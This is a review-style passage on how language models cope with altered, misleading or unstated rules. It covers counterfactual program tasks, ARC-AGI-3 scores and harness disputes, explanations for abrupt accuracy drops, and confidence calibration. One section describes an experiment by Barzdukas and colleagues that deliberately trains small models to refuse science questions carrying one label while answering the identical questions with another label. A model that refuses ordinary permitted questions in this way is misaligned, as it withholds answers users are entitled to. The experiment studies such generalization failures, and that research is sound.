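The program picks a whole number `r` from 2 to 8 and keeps it hidden. Suppose `f(20)` returned 23, and the model has to work out what `f(10)` would have returned with the same `r`. Because 20 is above 15, the result was either 20 + `r` or 20 × `r`. No whole number times 20 makes 23, so `r` must have been 3, and `f(10)` would have returned 3 − 10, or −7. In the intervention version, the prompt gives `r` as 3, and the model only has to calculate 3 − 10.

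Sometimes several hidden values fit the outcome. If the program divided its result by 10 and returned the remainder, an output of 0 for an input of 20 would mean that `r` was 5, 6, 7 or 8. Each gives a different answer for an input of 10. A reply has to list all four to count as an exact match.

Vashishtha and colleagues write that two reasoning models, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, were nearly perfect on interventions but got less than half of the counterfactual questions right. By exact match, the models scored below half on counterfactual questions only for programs with three hidden values, where o4-mini scored 42.3% and QwQ-32B 41.3%. On the other three sets of programs, o4-mini scored between 74.4% and 90.2%.

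The counterfactual questions also require more work, because with three hidden values and one known output there may be many combinations to check, and the prompts did not allow the models to run code. Because the programs do not contradict anything the models learned in training, the near-perfect intervention scores show that these models could follow unfamiliar instructions exactly, but not that they could set aside a habit such as carrying at ten.

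Word problems produced a similar gap. In one, Ravi orders six catering trays at $68 each, gets a 14% discount, and pays an unstated service fee on each tray. The total is $353.88, and the task is to find the cost of 11 trays. Six discounted trays come to $350.88, so the fee is 50 cents a tray and the answer is $648.78. GPT-4o solved 68.6% of such problems, compared with 93.1% when the problem included the missing amount. The gap was narrower for Qwen2.5-72B, which solved 73.1% and 79.7% respectively.

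Vashishtha and colleagues also trained small models on short programs with if-else conditions and tested them on other kinds of program. They trained some models to imitate a stronger model's solutions and others with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test programs | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
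| Short if-else, as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer if-else | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Three hidden values | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Imitation helped most on programs like those in training and did not improve performance on while loops. The benefits of reinforcement learning extended further, although a score of 8.1% is still very low. Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini rate the plan and the calculations in each solution separately. The models trained by reinforcement learning had the best plans, but their calculations were much worse on the two hardest sets. Many of their remaining errors were therefore probably mistakes in carrying out a sound method.

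Everyday what-if questions rarely have a single right answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) put 220 of them to six models and had GPT-5.4 mark the explanations on whether they spelled out their causal links and covered the points on a checklist. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.62%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11%. One weakness was "premise drift", in which a reply strays from the imagined premise, for example by assuming that the real world's history still holds. However, the study did not include matching questions about the real world, so the marks do not show how much of the difficulty came from the changed premise. The judge and the top-scoring model also came from the same company.

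### Rules that do not apply to the question

A model that follows every rule in its prompt will make the opposite mistake. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 3,500 prompts about false theories in subjects such as physics, biology and history. Each prompt gives several worked examples that follow the false rule and then asks a question that calls for the real one. Only the wording hints that the rule is false, for example by presenting it as someone's personal theory. A prompt could describe an amateur's idea that doubling an object's weight halves the time it takes to fall, work through some examples, and then ask how long a real object would take.

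Li and colleagues calculated how often replies matched the real answer, counting only those that matched either the real answer or the false one. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share at 55.1%, followed by Kimi K3 at 44.8%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest at 13.6%. Five of the six models therefore followed the false rule more often than the real one. The real answers relied on principles from school and undergraduate textbooks, so lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

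The worked examples had much more influence than the description of the theory. In the Qwen3 base models, removing the examples raised the share of real answers by an average of 29.8 percentage points, compared with 7.5 points for removing the description. Larger models were better at learning from examples in general, but slightly worse at resisting misleading ones. Being misled by examples is less surprising in base models than in chatbots, because base models are not trained to follow instructions and mainly continue the text they are given.

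The same answer could be right in one of these tests and wrong in the other. Chen and colleagues marked a model wrong for answering that 12 has six divisors. Li and colleagues would have marked it wrong for answering five if the prompt had presented the altered method as someone's personal theory and then asked how many divisors 12 really has. A model that always followed the rule in the prompt would get full marks on the first test and none on the second. To do well on both, it has to infer from the wording whether the rule applies to the question. That can be difficult even for people, who might take a run of consistent examples as a sign of how to answer the next question. Human scores would help show how clear the prompts are.

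Training can improve this judgement. Li and colleagues trained four models on pairs of prompts that asked the same question, where the rule behind the examples applied in only one prompt of each pair. The trained models scored an average of 5.84% higher than the originals on a test of learning from valid examples and 9.20% higher on giving real answers. Existing methods that train models only to follow examples lowered accuracy on real answers by up to 14.95 points.

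### Rules that changed after training

Software interfaces, the commands through which one program uses another, often change after a model's training ends. For example, pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, once had an `append` method for adding rows. Version 2.0 removed it in 2023, and programmers now use `concat` instead. Training data that ends in 2022 does not include this change. A later model's training data may include it, but also contains years of older code, so the model may still recommend `append`.

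A call to a missing method causes an error as soon as the program reaches it, so an agent that can run code has a chance to correct itself. Other changes cause no error. In Python 2, `7 / 2` gives 3 because dividing whole numbers rounds down, but in Python 3 it gives 3.5. The expression is valid in both versions, so a model that assumes the wrong one can write a program that runs normally but returns wrong numbers. A similar problem arises when a customer asks about a shop's refund period, because nothing in the question contradicts the old answer.

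Even if a developer puts the version number or the current documentation in the prompt, the model may revert to the old rule, as Qwen2.5 did with the order of operations. It may also apply a rule that is not in force, such as a draft refund policy retrieved in the same search as the current one. The two experiments make both errors plausible, but neither used real changes to software or policies, and only small models from 2024 were shown to ignore stated rules.

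Researchers could measure how often current models make such errors by asking them the same questions with no documentation, current documentation and outdated documentation. Comparing the results would distinguish errors caused by missing information from failures to use information in the prompt.

### Rules that a model has to discover

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn rules that nobody states. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, announced it on 25 March 2026. It consists of 135 hand-designed, turn-based games. A player can see the game and act on it, but gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The games have several levels, and later levels can introduce new mechanics.

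ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which the player must reproduce a target picture by turning a container and dipping it in paint. By its fourth step, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the action that turned the container, and by its sixth, the one that applied the paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

The models also tended to mistake new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong, much as models mistook the altered riddles for the familiar versions. In a game about key combinations, GPT-5.5 assumed that it was playing Breakout. ARC Prize found that these mistakes led the models to waste actions testing rules that did not apply.

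Early success could hurt later performance. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. The second level depended on pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its error. It scored 2.04% on the whole game. Because a model can finish a level and still score this low, a score near zero does not mean that it learned nothing.

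ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is more demanding than a typical participant's performance.

### ARC-AGI-3 scores from March to September 2026

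The best score at the launch in March was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. These results and those in the table come from the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves.

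| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The test changed slightly during this period. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports a new default prompt that explicitly invites models to carry information forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost an estimated $40,000. The new prompt may have contributed to the rise in scores since spring, but it was already in use when the best score doubled between July and September. Opus 5 ran only at the "high" reasoning setting, where Astra scored 54.8%. Astra's 62.7% came from the "max" setting.

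Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize used a harness with OpenAI's features for managing context, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, well above its best result in the Standard harness. Runs in this harness also cost less.

OpenAI had already objected to the standard setup. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings enabled. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both positions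 are reasonable, but people have to compare scores from the same setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score in the setup used for Sol's 7.8% is 62.7%.

Given the effect of the harness, some of the earlier failures that looked like an inability to learn rules were probably an inability to keep track of them. A model that loses its reasoning after every move may work out a rule and then have to work it out again. This cannot explain every failure, since Opus 4.7 sometimes held on to a wrong theory for a long time.

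Astra's results show that language models can learn rules they have never seen, at least in games like these, although scores in April 2026 were below 1%. A near-zero score on a new test is therefore poor evidence of a permanent limit, even when it accurately describes the models tested. In the adapted harness, Astra at its highest setting also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

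It is harder to tell whether Astra became better at learning unfamiliar rules in general or mainly at learning the rules of small puzzle games. Developers can train models on the 25 public games or on similar games they make themselves. The official scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, so this practice would not reveal their rules, but it could teach a model how such games tend to work and which experiments to try first.

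ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. It also notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. In a deterministic game, an action always has the same effect in the same situation, so a few experiments can establish what it does. Outside games, results may vary for reasons that a model cannot observe, and a model that gives a wrong answer about a refund policy may get no feedback.

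The games also start out unfamiliar. Later levels can add mechanics, but the overall scores do not measure how quickly a model gives up a rule that used to work. To test this, researchers could let a model master a game, change one rule without notice, and count the actions the model needs to adapt. A second version that changes only the colours would show how much of the delay came from the new appearance.

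## Why performance can fall abruptly

A model that has mastered a game may do worse when one rule changes than if it had never learned the game. This may explain sharp drops like the one Gao and colleagues report for X-RAY's restructured questions. Other possible explanations are that small errors accumulate over a long solution, that training changes when a model uses an ability rather than the ability itself, or that the test makes a gradual decline look sudden. Several of these can be true at once, but they predict different errors.

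### When a learned rule does harm

The simplest example is a linear learner, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an input by a weight and adding the results. Suppose it has learned the weights $b$ perfectly, but the correct weights at test time are $b'$. If the features are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its average squared error is

$$E\left[(b \cdot x - b' \cdot x)^2\right] = |b-b'|^2$$

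An untrained learner that always predicted zero would have an error of $|b'|^2$. Training therefore does harm when

$$|b-b'|^2 > |b'|^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad |b|^2 > 2\,b \cdot b'$$

If the learned weights $b$ and the new correct weights $b'$ have the same length, the trained learner does worse than always predicting zero when the angle between them is more than 60 degrees (a cosine below 1/2). For example, suppose $b$ is (1, 0), so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. If the correct weights change to (0.6, 0.8), the learner's error is 0.8, and its training still helps a little. If they change to (0.28, 0.96), its error is 1.44, which is worse than predicting zero every time.

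Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, extend this to learners with limited, noisy data. They study ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, and derive its exact error when the numbers of examples and features are both very large. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the old and new weights, and let $\kappa$ be the length of the new weights divided by that of the old ones. With equally variable features and the penalty tuned for the original task, the threshold is

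$$\kappa \cos\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Above the threshold, the shift is weak enough that more training data reduces the error, but below it the shift is so strong that any amount of training data does harm. The amount of noise doesn't affect the threshold. If some features keep their old effect and the rest stop having any, training helps only when more than half of the features keep theirs.

The effect of more data can also reverse partway through training. A learner needs more data to learn the effects of features that vary little. If only those effects change under the shift, error on the new data may fall while the model learns the effects that still hold, then rise as it learns the outdated ones.

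Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. They trained it to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. When the test question followed a very different rule from the examples, adding more examples made its predictions worse.

This theory explains how learning can be worse than not learning, but it doesn't predict a sudden jump in error. With $b$ and $b'$ both of length 1, the fully trained learner's error is $2(1-\cos\theta)$, which rises smoothly as the angle $\theta$ widens. The threshold is the angle beyond which more data no longer helps.

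The result also does not transfer directly to language models. The linear learner has one set of weights and cannot detect a change in the rule, whereas a language model has learned many methods, and an edited problem usually contains the information needed to select the right one. Always predicting zero has no natural equivalent for a language model, because an untrained model could not interpret the question.

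If a previously learned rule interferes with a new one, more practice with the old rule should worsen performance under the new rule, not just leave it unchanged. The closest parallel so far is the matrix-rank experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which practice on one kind of problem lowered accuracy on another.

### Small errors over many steps

A model can also fail while using the right rule. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. The table shows how quickly this probability falls as $n$ grows.

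| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | below 0.1% |

If an unfamiliar notation lowered accuracy from 99% to 95% per step, success on a 50-step problem would fall from 61% to 8%. On a single-step problem, the same change would be hard to notice.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this reasoning to work out how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate $s$. Under the same assumptions, the length is

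$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. When accuracy is already high, small gains or losses in accuracy therefore greatly change the number of steps. The assumptions did not hold exactly in the paper's experiments. Step accuracy was not constant over long tasks, and models could correct some of their mistakes.

Average step accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of a set of 50-step problems and gets 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 95%, and it solves about 50% of the problems. If each step independently had a 95% chance of being right, it would solve only about 8%. To test this explanation, researchers would have to measure how errors are distributed across problems and steps.

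Compounding errors probably contributed to the failures in Brainfuck, where programs are long, and they help explain why agents that could correct their mistakes did much better. They cannot explain failures on the cowboy riddle, which requires only counting from Friday to Monday.

### Abilities that a model has but does not use

A model may also keep an ability but stop using it in some situations. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such models in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, and ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-3. Every question came in two versions, identical except for a label reading "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B".

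They first trained the model to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. Each reply began with the character's name. After this training, the model replied as each character about half the time.

Barzdukas and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model began replying as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65.1%, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The B questions were the same as the A questions, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the drop. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

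A short calculation shows how this happens. Let $w$ be the probability that the model replies as Alice, and let $a$ be each character's accuracy on the questions it answers. Then

$$\text{accuracy on A} = aw, \qquad \text{accuracy on B} = a(1-w)$$

Rewarding correct answers on A increases $w$, so accuracy on B falls even if $a$ never changes. With $a = 0.6$, raising $w$ from 0.5 to 1 doubles accuracy on A from 30% to 60%. Preliminary runs that sampled replies at random gave the same figures. In the main results, accuracy on A started at 40%, probably because they came from a deterministic setting that magnified a small initial preference for one character.

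The pattern also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when A and B were different sets of questions. In another version, where the labels were years, the model initially refused most questions dated after 2024. Training on 2025 questions, and then on 2026 questions, improved accuracy for each of those years, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. Repeatedly retraining such a model on its latest failures would fix those failures without preventing new ones.

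The refusals in these experiments were part of the design. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, an ICLR 2026 abstract of the work, acknowledges that the setup may not closely resemble natural failures. The experiments show that this kind of failure is possible, but not that it caused any of the drops in ordinary models.

If selection is the cause, the right cue should restore the missing ability without further training. For the artificial model, the cue might be "I am Bob" at the start of its reply to a B question. A cue could not help a model that had never learned to answer the question.

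### Practised sequences of steps

A model may also learn each step of a solution without learning to combine the steps in new ways. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that step-by-step reasoning largely reproduces patterns from the training data. They trained models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the models had seen.

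The models learned two operations. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string and the answer.

Models trained on three of the four possible sequences of two operations solved new strings perfectly when the sequence was familiar. On the fourth sequence, shifting twice, they produced a completely correct solution only 0.01% of the time. They always got the intermediate string right but almost always got the answer wrong.

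The same thing happened when the missing sequence was two rotations. The correct solution for APPLE is NCCYR and then APPLE again, because two rotations of 13 places restore each letter. Zhao and colleagues report that the models followed the most similar sequence in their training data, a rotation and then a shift. For APPLE, that would give the wrong answer CCYRN.

In another test, models that had only practised rotating and then shifting had to shift first and then rotate. They always got the right answer, because the order does not affect it, but they never wrote the correct intermediate string. They had apparently kept using the order they had practised, which checking only the answers would not have revealed.

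Accuracy on the missing sequences rose quickly in a further round of training, even though those sequences made up only 0.015% of the data. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or removing letters to produce four.

The experiment shows that a model's performance can collapse on a new combination of operations it can perform individually. But training on only three sequences of two operations may do little to teach a model that any operation can follow any other, because it could do equally well in training by learning three separate procedures. Large language models train on far more varied material, which may teach them to combine steps more generally. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they further trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on their data, but the tasks were just as narrow. They acknowledge that letter strings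 lack much of the complexity of ordinary language.

They also prove an upper limit on a model's average error under shift:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the average error on test problems, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on $n$ training examples, and $B$ is the largest possible error on a single problem. $\Delta$ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The last term allows for a training sample that is unrepresentative by chance, and the limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

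This limit does not explain the collapse. No average error can exceed $B$, so once $\Delta$ reaches 1/2, the formula is consistent with any result from perfect performance to complete failure. A test that uses only missing sequences has a $\Delta$ of 1. The evidence for the explanation is that the errors followed sequences the models had been trained on.

### Sparser internal activity

A model's internal activity also changes when inputs are unfamiliar. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined the last hidden state, which the model uses to predict the next token. It tended to become sparser with harder questions, longer contexts or more answer options, meaning that a smaller set of its numbers accounted for most of the activity.

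To study how this develops, they trained models on invented facts and logical rules. After 2,500 training steps, the largest, with 1.34 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Test | Accuracy | Share of activity in the top 5% of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized facts | 81% | 29.60% |
| Familiar combinations of rules | 63% | 29.75% |
| Out-of-distribution problems | 38% | 30.11% |

Accuracy fell by 43 points while sparsity barely changed. Sparsity showed no clear trend in the smaller models, although their accuracy also fell. These results do not suggest that internal activity suddenly breaks down when a model starts to fail.

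Jin and colleagues interpret the pattern as a learned response that depends on familiarity, not as a breakdown. With training, a model spreads its activity over more of the hidden state, but on unfamiliar inputs it relies on a narrower part. This narrowing could help the model focus on the features that still apply, or it could just be a sign of incomplete learning.

Sparsity alone also does not show how capable a model is. During training, the share of activity in the top 5% of positions rose from about 27.5% to almost 32%, then fell to about 28%. The model therefore had nearly the same sparsity before it had learned anything as when its accuracy was about 75%.

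Jin and colleagues put the measure to practical use by choosing worked examples whose sparsity matched that of the question. With these examples, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.6% on MATH-500, compared with 75.2% for an existing selection method, a difference of seven questions out of 500. This result suggests that sparsity may help to estimate difficulty, but it doesn't show that sparse activity causes errors. To test that, researchers would have to change the sparsity directly and see whether accuracy changed.

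### Problems with cliffs of their own

The problem itself may become much harder at a certain point. In a satisfiability problem, the task is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. Take these four conditions on A and B:

- A or B is true.
- A is true or B is false.
- A is false or B is true.
- A or B is false.

The first three conditions leave one solution, in which both variables are true. Adding each condition is a constraint refinement, but the fourth rules out that solution and changes the answer from yes to no.

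Large random problems have a similar threshold. When each condition involves three variables, almost all problems with fewer than about 4.3 conditions per variable have a solution, and almost none with more do. Solvers usually take longest near this threshold. If problems near it were also hard for language models, their accuracy could drop suddenly even when the rules and format were familiar.

Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tested whether problems that are harder for a solver are also harder for language models. The study compared two families of problems that have no solution. The families have almost the same number of conditions per variable, but one is much harder for a solver, which ran into up to 51 times as many dead ends on the largest problems. Verma gave three models smaller problems from both families and asked whether each problem had a solution.

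Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 did better on the family that is easier for solvers, by 20 and 17 points. Llama 4 did worse on it by 32 points. Across all three models, the difference was only 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. The models also did badly on random problems with many more conditions per variable, which a solver could quickly show to have no solution. Llama 3.3 got 27% of these right, Mistral 2% and Llama 4 none.

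Changing how a problem looked had a larger effect on one model. In a third family of problems, Verma renamed the variables and reordered the conditions, which does not change the difficulty for an ideal solver. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7%. Llama 4 scored close to zero on both versions, so the change could hardly lower its score.

The study covers only yes-or-no questions, whose answers a model can guess, and the three models do not use extended reasoning. It still shows that a peak in solver effort is not enough to explain a drop in a model's accuracy. If the drop comes from the difficulty of the task, accuracy should also fall on equally difficult problems in a familiar form.

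### Strict scoring and output limits

The scoring method can also make a decline look more abrupt. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with even one mistake. In the letter experiment, exact matches fell from 100% to 0.01% on the missing sequence, but an edit-distance score, which reflects how many characters need changing, rose only from 0 to 0.13. BLEU, which measures text overlap and equals 1 for a perfect match, fell from 1 to 0.69.

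However, partial credit can overstate performance. These scores covered the whole solution, including the intermediate string, which was always right, but the answer itself was almost always wrong. Someone who needed the answer would care about the exact-match result, while a researcher studying how the failure developed would need both measures.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested models with and without extended reasoning on puzzles made harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people crossing a river. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on harder ones, but both kinds scored zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that extended reasoning delayed the collapse but did not remove the underlying limitation. The paper has been disputed, largely over scoring and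 output length.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how such a collapse could occur without any sudden loss of ability. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^N-1$ moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the length. A model that got 99.9% of moves right and never corrected a mistake would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. Its success rate would fall sharply as disks were added, even though its accuracy per move stayed the same.

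An output limit can make the drop steeper. Suppose each move takes ten tokens to write and a model can write at most 64,000 tokens. It can list the 4,095 moves that a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 12 disks requires, but not the 8,191 required for 13. Even a model that made no mistakes would score zero with 13 disks if it had to list every move.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes a similar objection. It argues that models stopped short partly because of output limits, that automatic scoring marked them wrong on unsolvable puzzles, and that move count is a poor measure of difficulty. It recommends accepting other answer formats, such as a program that generates the moves. One of its authors credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

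These objections weaken the claim of a fundamental limit, but they do not explain errors in solutions that would have fitted well within the output limit, or failures on solvable puzzles. Asking for a program would also test a different ability. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks, so a model could reproduce one without being able to carry out a long series of moves itself. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know where the first wrong move occurred, as well as the final scores.

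### What the first wrong step would reveal

The position and type of the first error could distinguish between most of these explanations. Base-9 addition is a convenient test because each column is a separate step. The base-9 and base-10 rules give different digits when a column's sum, including any carry, is nine or more. For example, 35 + 26 is 62 in base 9 and 61 in base 10.

Researchers could give a model 20-digit sums and vary how many columns reach nine. The length would stay the same, so longer answers could not explain a fall in accuracy. The researchers could also compare the results with base-10 sums that have the same number of carries, repeat each sum several times, and score individual columns as well as complete answers.

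| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A learned rule does harm | First errors occur in columns that reach nine and match the base-10 digit; more practice in base 10 makes them more common |
| Small errors accumulate | First errors occur in all kinds of column and often match neither rule |
| The model selects the wrong behaviour | Whole answers follow either base 9 or base 10, and a short cue can switch between them |
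| The model repeats practised sequences | Accuracy drops for combinations of carries that are missing from its base-9 training data |
| The task is harder | Base-10 sums with the same number of carries show a similar drop |
| Scoring exaggerates the drop | Most columns are still right when the complete answers are wrong |

Some of these tests require control over a model's training. Researchers could train copies of a small model on different amounts of base-10 addition and different combinations of base-9 carries. To test whether sparse activity causes errors, researchers would have to change the hidden states of an open model while it worked on the same sums and check whether the first error moved, because the digits alone would not show the cause.

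## What happens to confidence when accuracy falls

A wrong digit in a base-9 sum does less harm if the model also gives a low probability that its answer is right. In experiments that made questions harder, prompts longer or spelling worse, stated confidence usually fell much less than accuracy, and in one experiment irrelevant text raised confidence slightly. Confidence measured by token probability or by agreement between samples did not always follow the same pattern.

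### Guessing a person's age at death

It is hard to tell whether confidence responds enough to difficulty without an independent measure of difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) provides one with a test called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is correct to within a set margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers preregistered the study.

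United States life tables give $q_i$, the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For a guess $k$ and a margin $r$, the probability of being right is

$$p(k, r) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of living to age $i$, given the age already reached. Suppose a woman is 100, and the chance of dying within the year is 30% at 100, 40% at 101 and 50% at 102. Her chance of dying at 100 is 30%, at 101 it is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%, and at 102 it is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. A guess of 101 with a margin of one year is therefore right 79% of the time. The best possible guess sets a ceiling on accuracy, and Michael and colleagues define difficulty as 1 minus that ceiling.

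Narrowing the margin is a constraint refinement because it rules out some guesses without allowing new ones. With a margin of 20 years, the eleven models stated an average confidence of 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. With a margin of one year, they stated 34.2%, and the true probability was 9.6%. Accuracy fell by 82 points between the easiest and hardest questions, but stated confidence fell by only 46. The models were underconfident on the easiest questions and overconfident on the hardest, a pattern psychologists have also found in people and call the hard-easy effect.

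The models' guesses were close to the best available. Their average accuracy was about 53%, and the ceiling was 56.8%. The models differed much more in how they adjusted their confidence, as these four show:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Rise in overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.5 points |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 1.9 points |
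| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 6.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 10.0 points |

Since accuracy was near the ceiling, it fell by roughly 10 points for every 10 points of added difficulty. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by the same amount, so its stated confidence must have stayed almost constant. DeepSeek-R1 lowered its confidence by about 9.5 points and so stayed well calibrated. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Extended reasoning may have helped, but some of the other six were also smaller or older. All eleven models date from 2024 or 2025.

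LifeEval makes it fairly easy for a model to adjust its confidence, because the prompt states the margin, and guessing within one year is harder than guessing within 20. When a small edit to a problem makes a familiar method wrong, the prompt doesn't state that the method no longer works.

Michael and colleagues also used five existing sets of questions. Across all the tests, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. They were overconfident on logic questions from a law school entrance exam, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident. The effect of difficulty is harder to isolate here than in LifeEval because the subject changes too. The researchers also kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which left 86 of the 230 logic questions.

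### Stated confidence and token probability on the same questions

The largest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy come from small models on a hard test. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, using several versions of the prompt. They got token probabilities by having each model answer directly with a letter, then asked it in a follow-up request to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

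| Model | Accuracy | ECE of token probability | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above mean token probability. The gap with accuracy matches the ECE of stated confidence, so nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence. For Llama-3.2-3B, this gap implies a mean stated confidence of about 85%, with an accuracy of 23%. Its mean token probability was within 9 points of its accuracy, so the same answers look fairly well calibrated by that measure.

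All the models remained overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. But on four easier benchmarks, including one on the sentiment of film reviews, the difference in ECE between the two measures was typically small or favoured stated confidence. The benchmarks differ in more than difficulty, just as the logic and science questions do.

Michael and colleagues found a different relationship in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence, which was often slightly better calibrated. When the probability was measured may explain much of the disagreement. In most of their tests, the models reasoned before answering. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, even if the reasoning is wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the probability of a letter given without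 reasoning. The models and questions also differed, so timing may not be the only cause.

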